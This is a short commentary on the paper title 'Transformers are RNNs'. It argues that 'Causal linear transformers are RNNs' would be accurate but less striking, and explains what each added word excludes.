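"Transformers are RNNs" needs only two more words to become the accurate "Causal linear transformers are RNNs". "Linear" excludes softmax attention, and "causal" excludes models that read in both directions. But a newcomer has to know both terms, and "linear transformer" has more than one meaning in this literature. The longer title is also much less surprising, because it no longer appears to be about the transformers that most people use.
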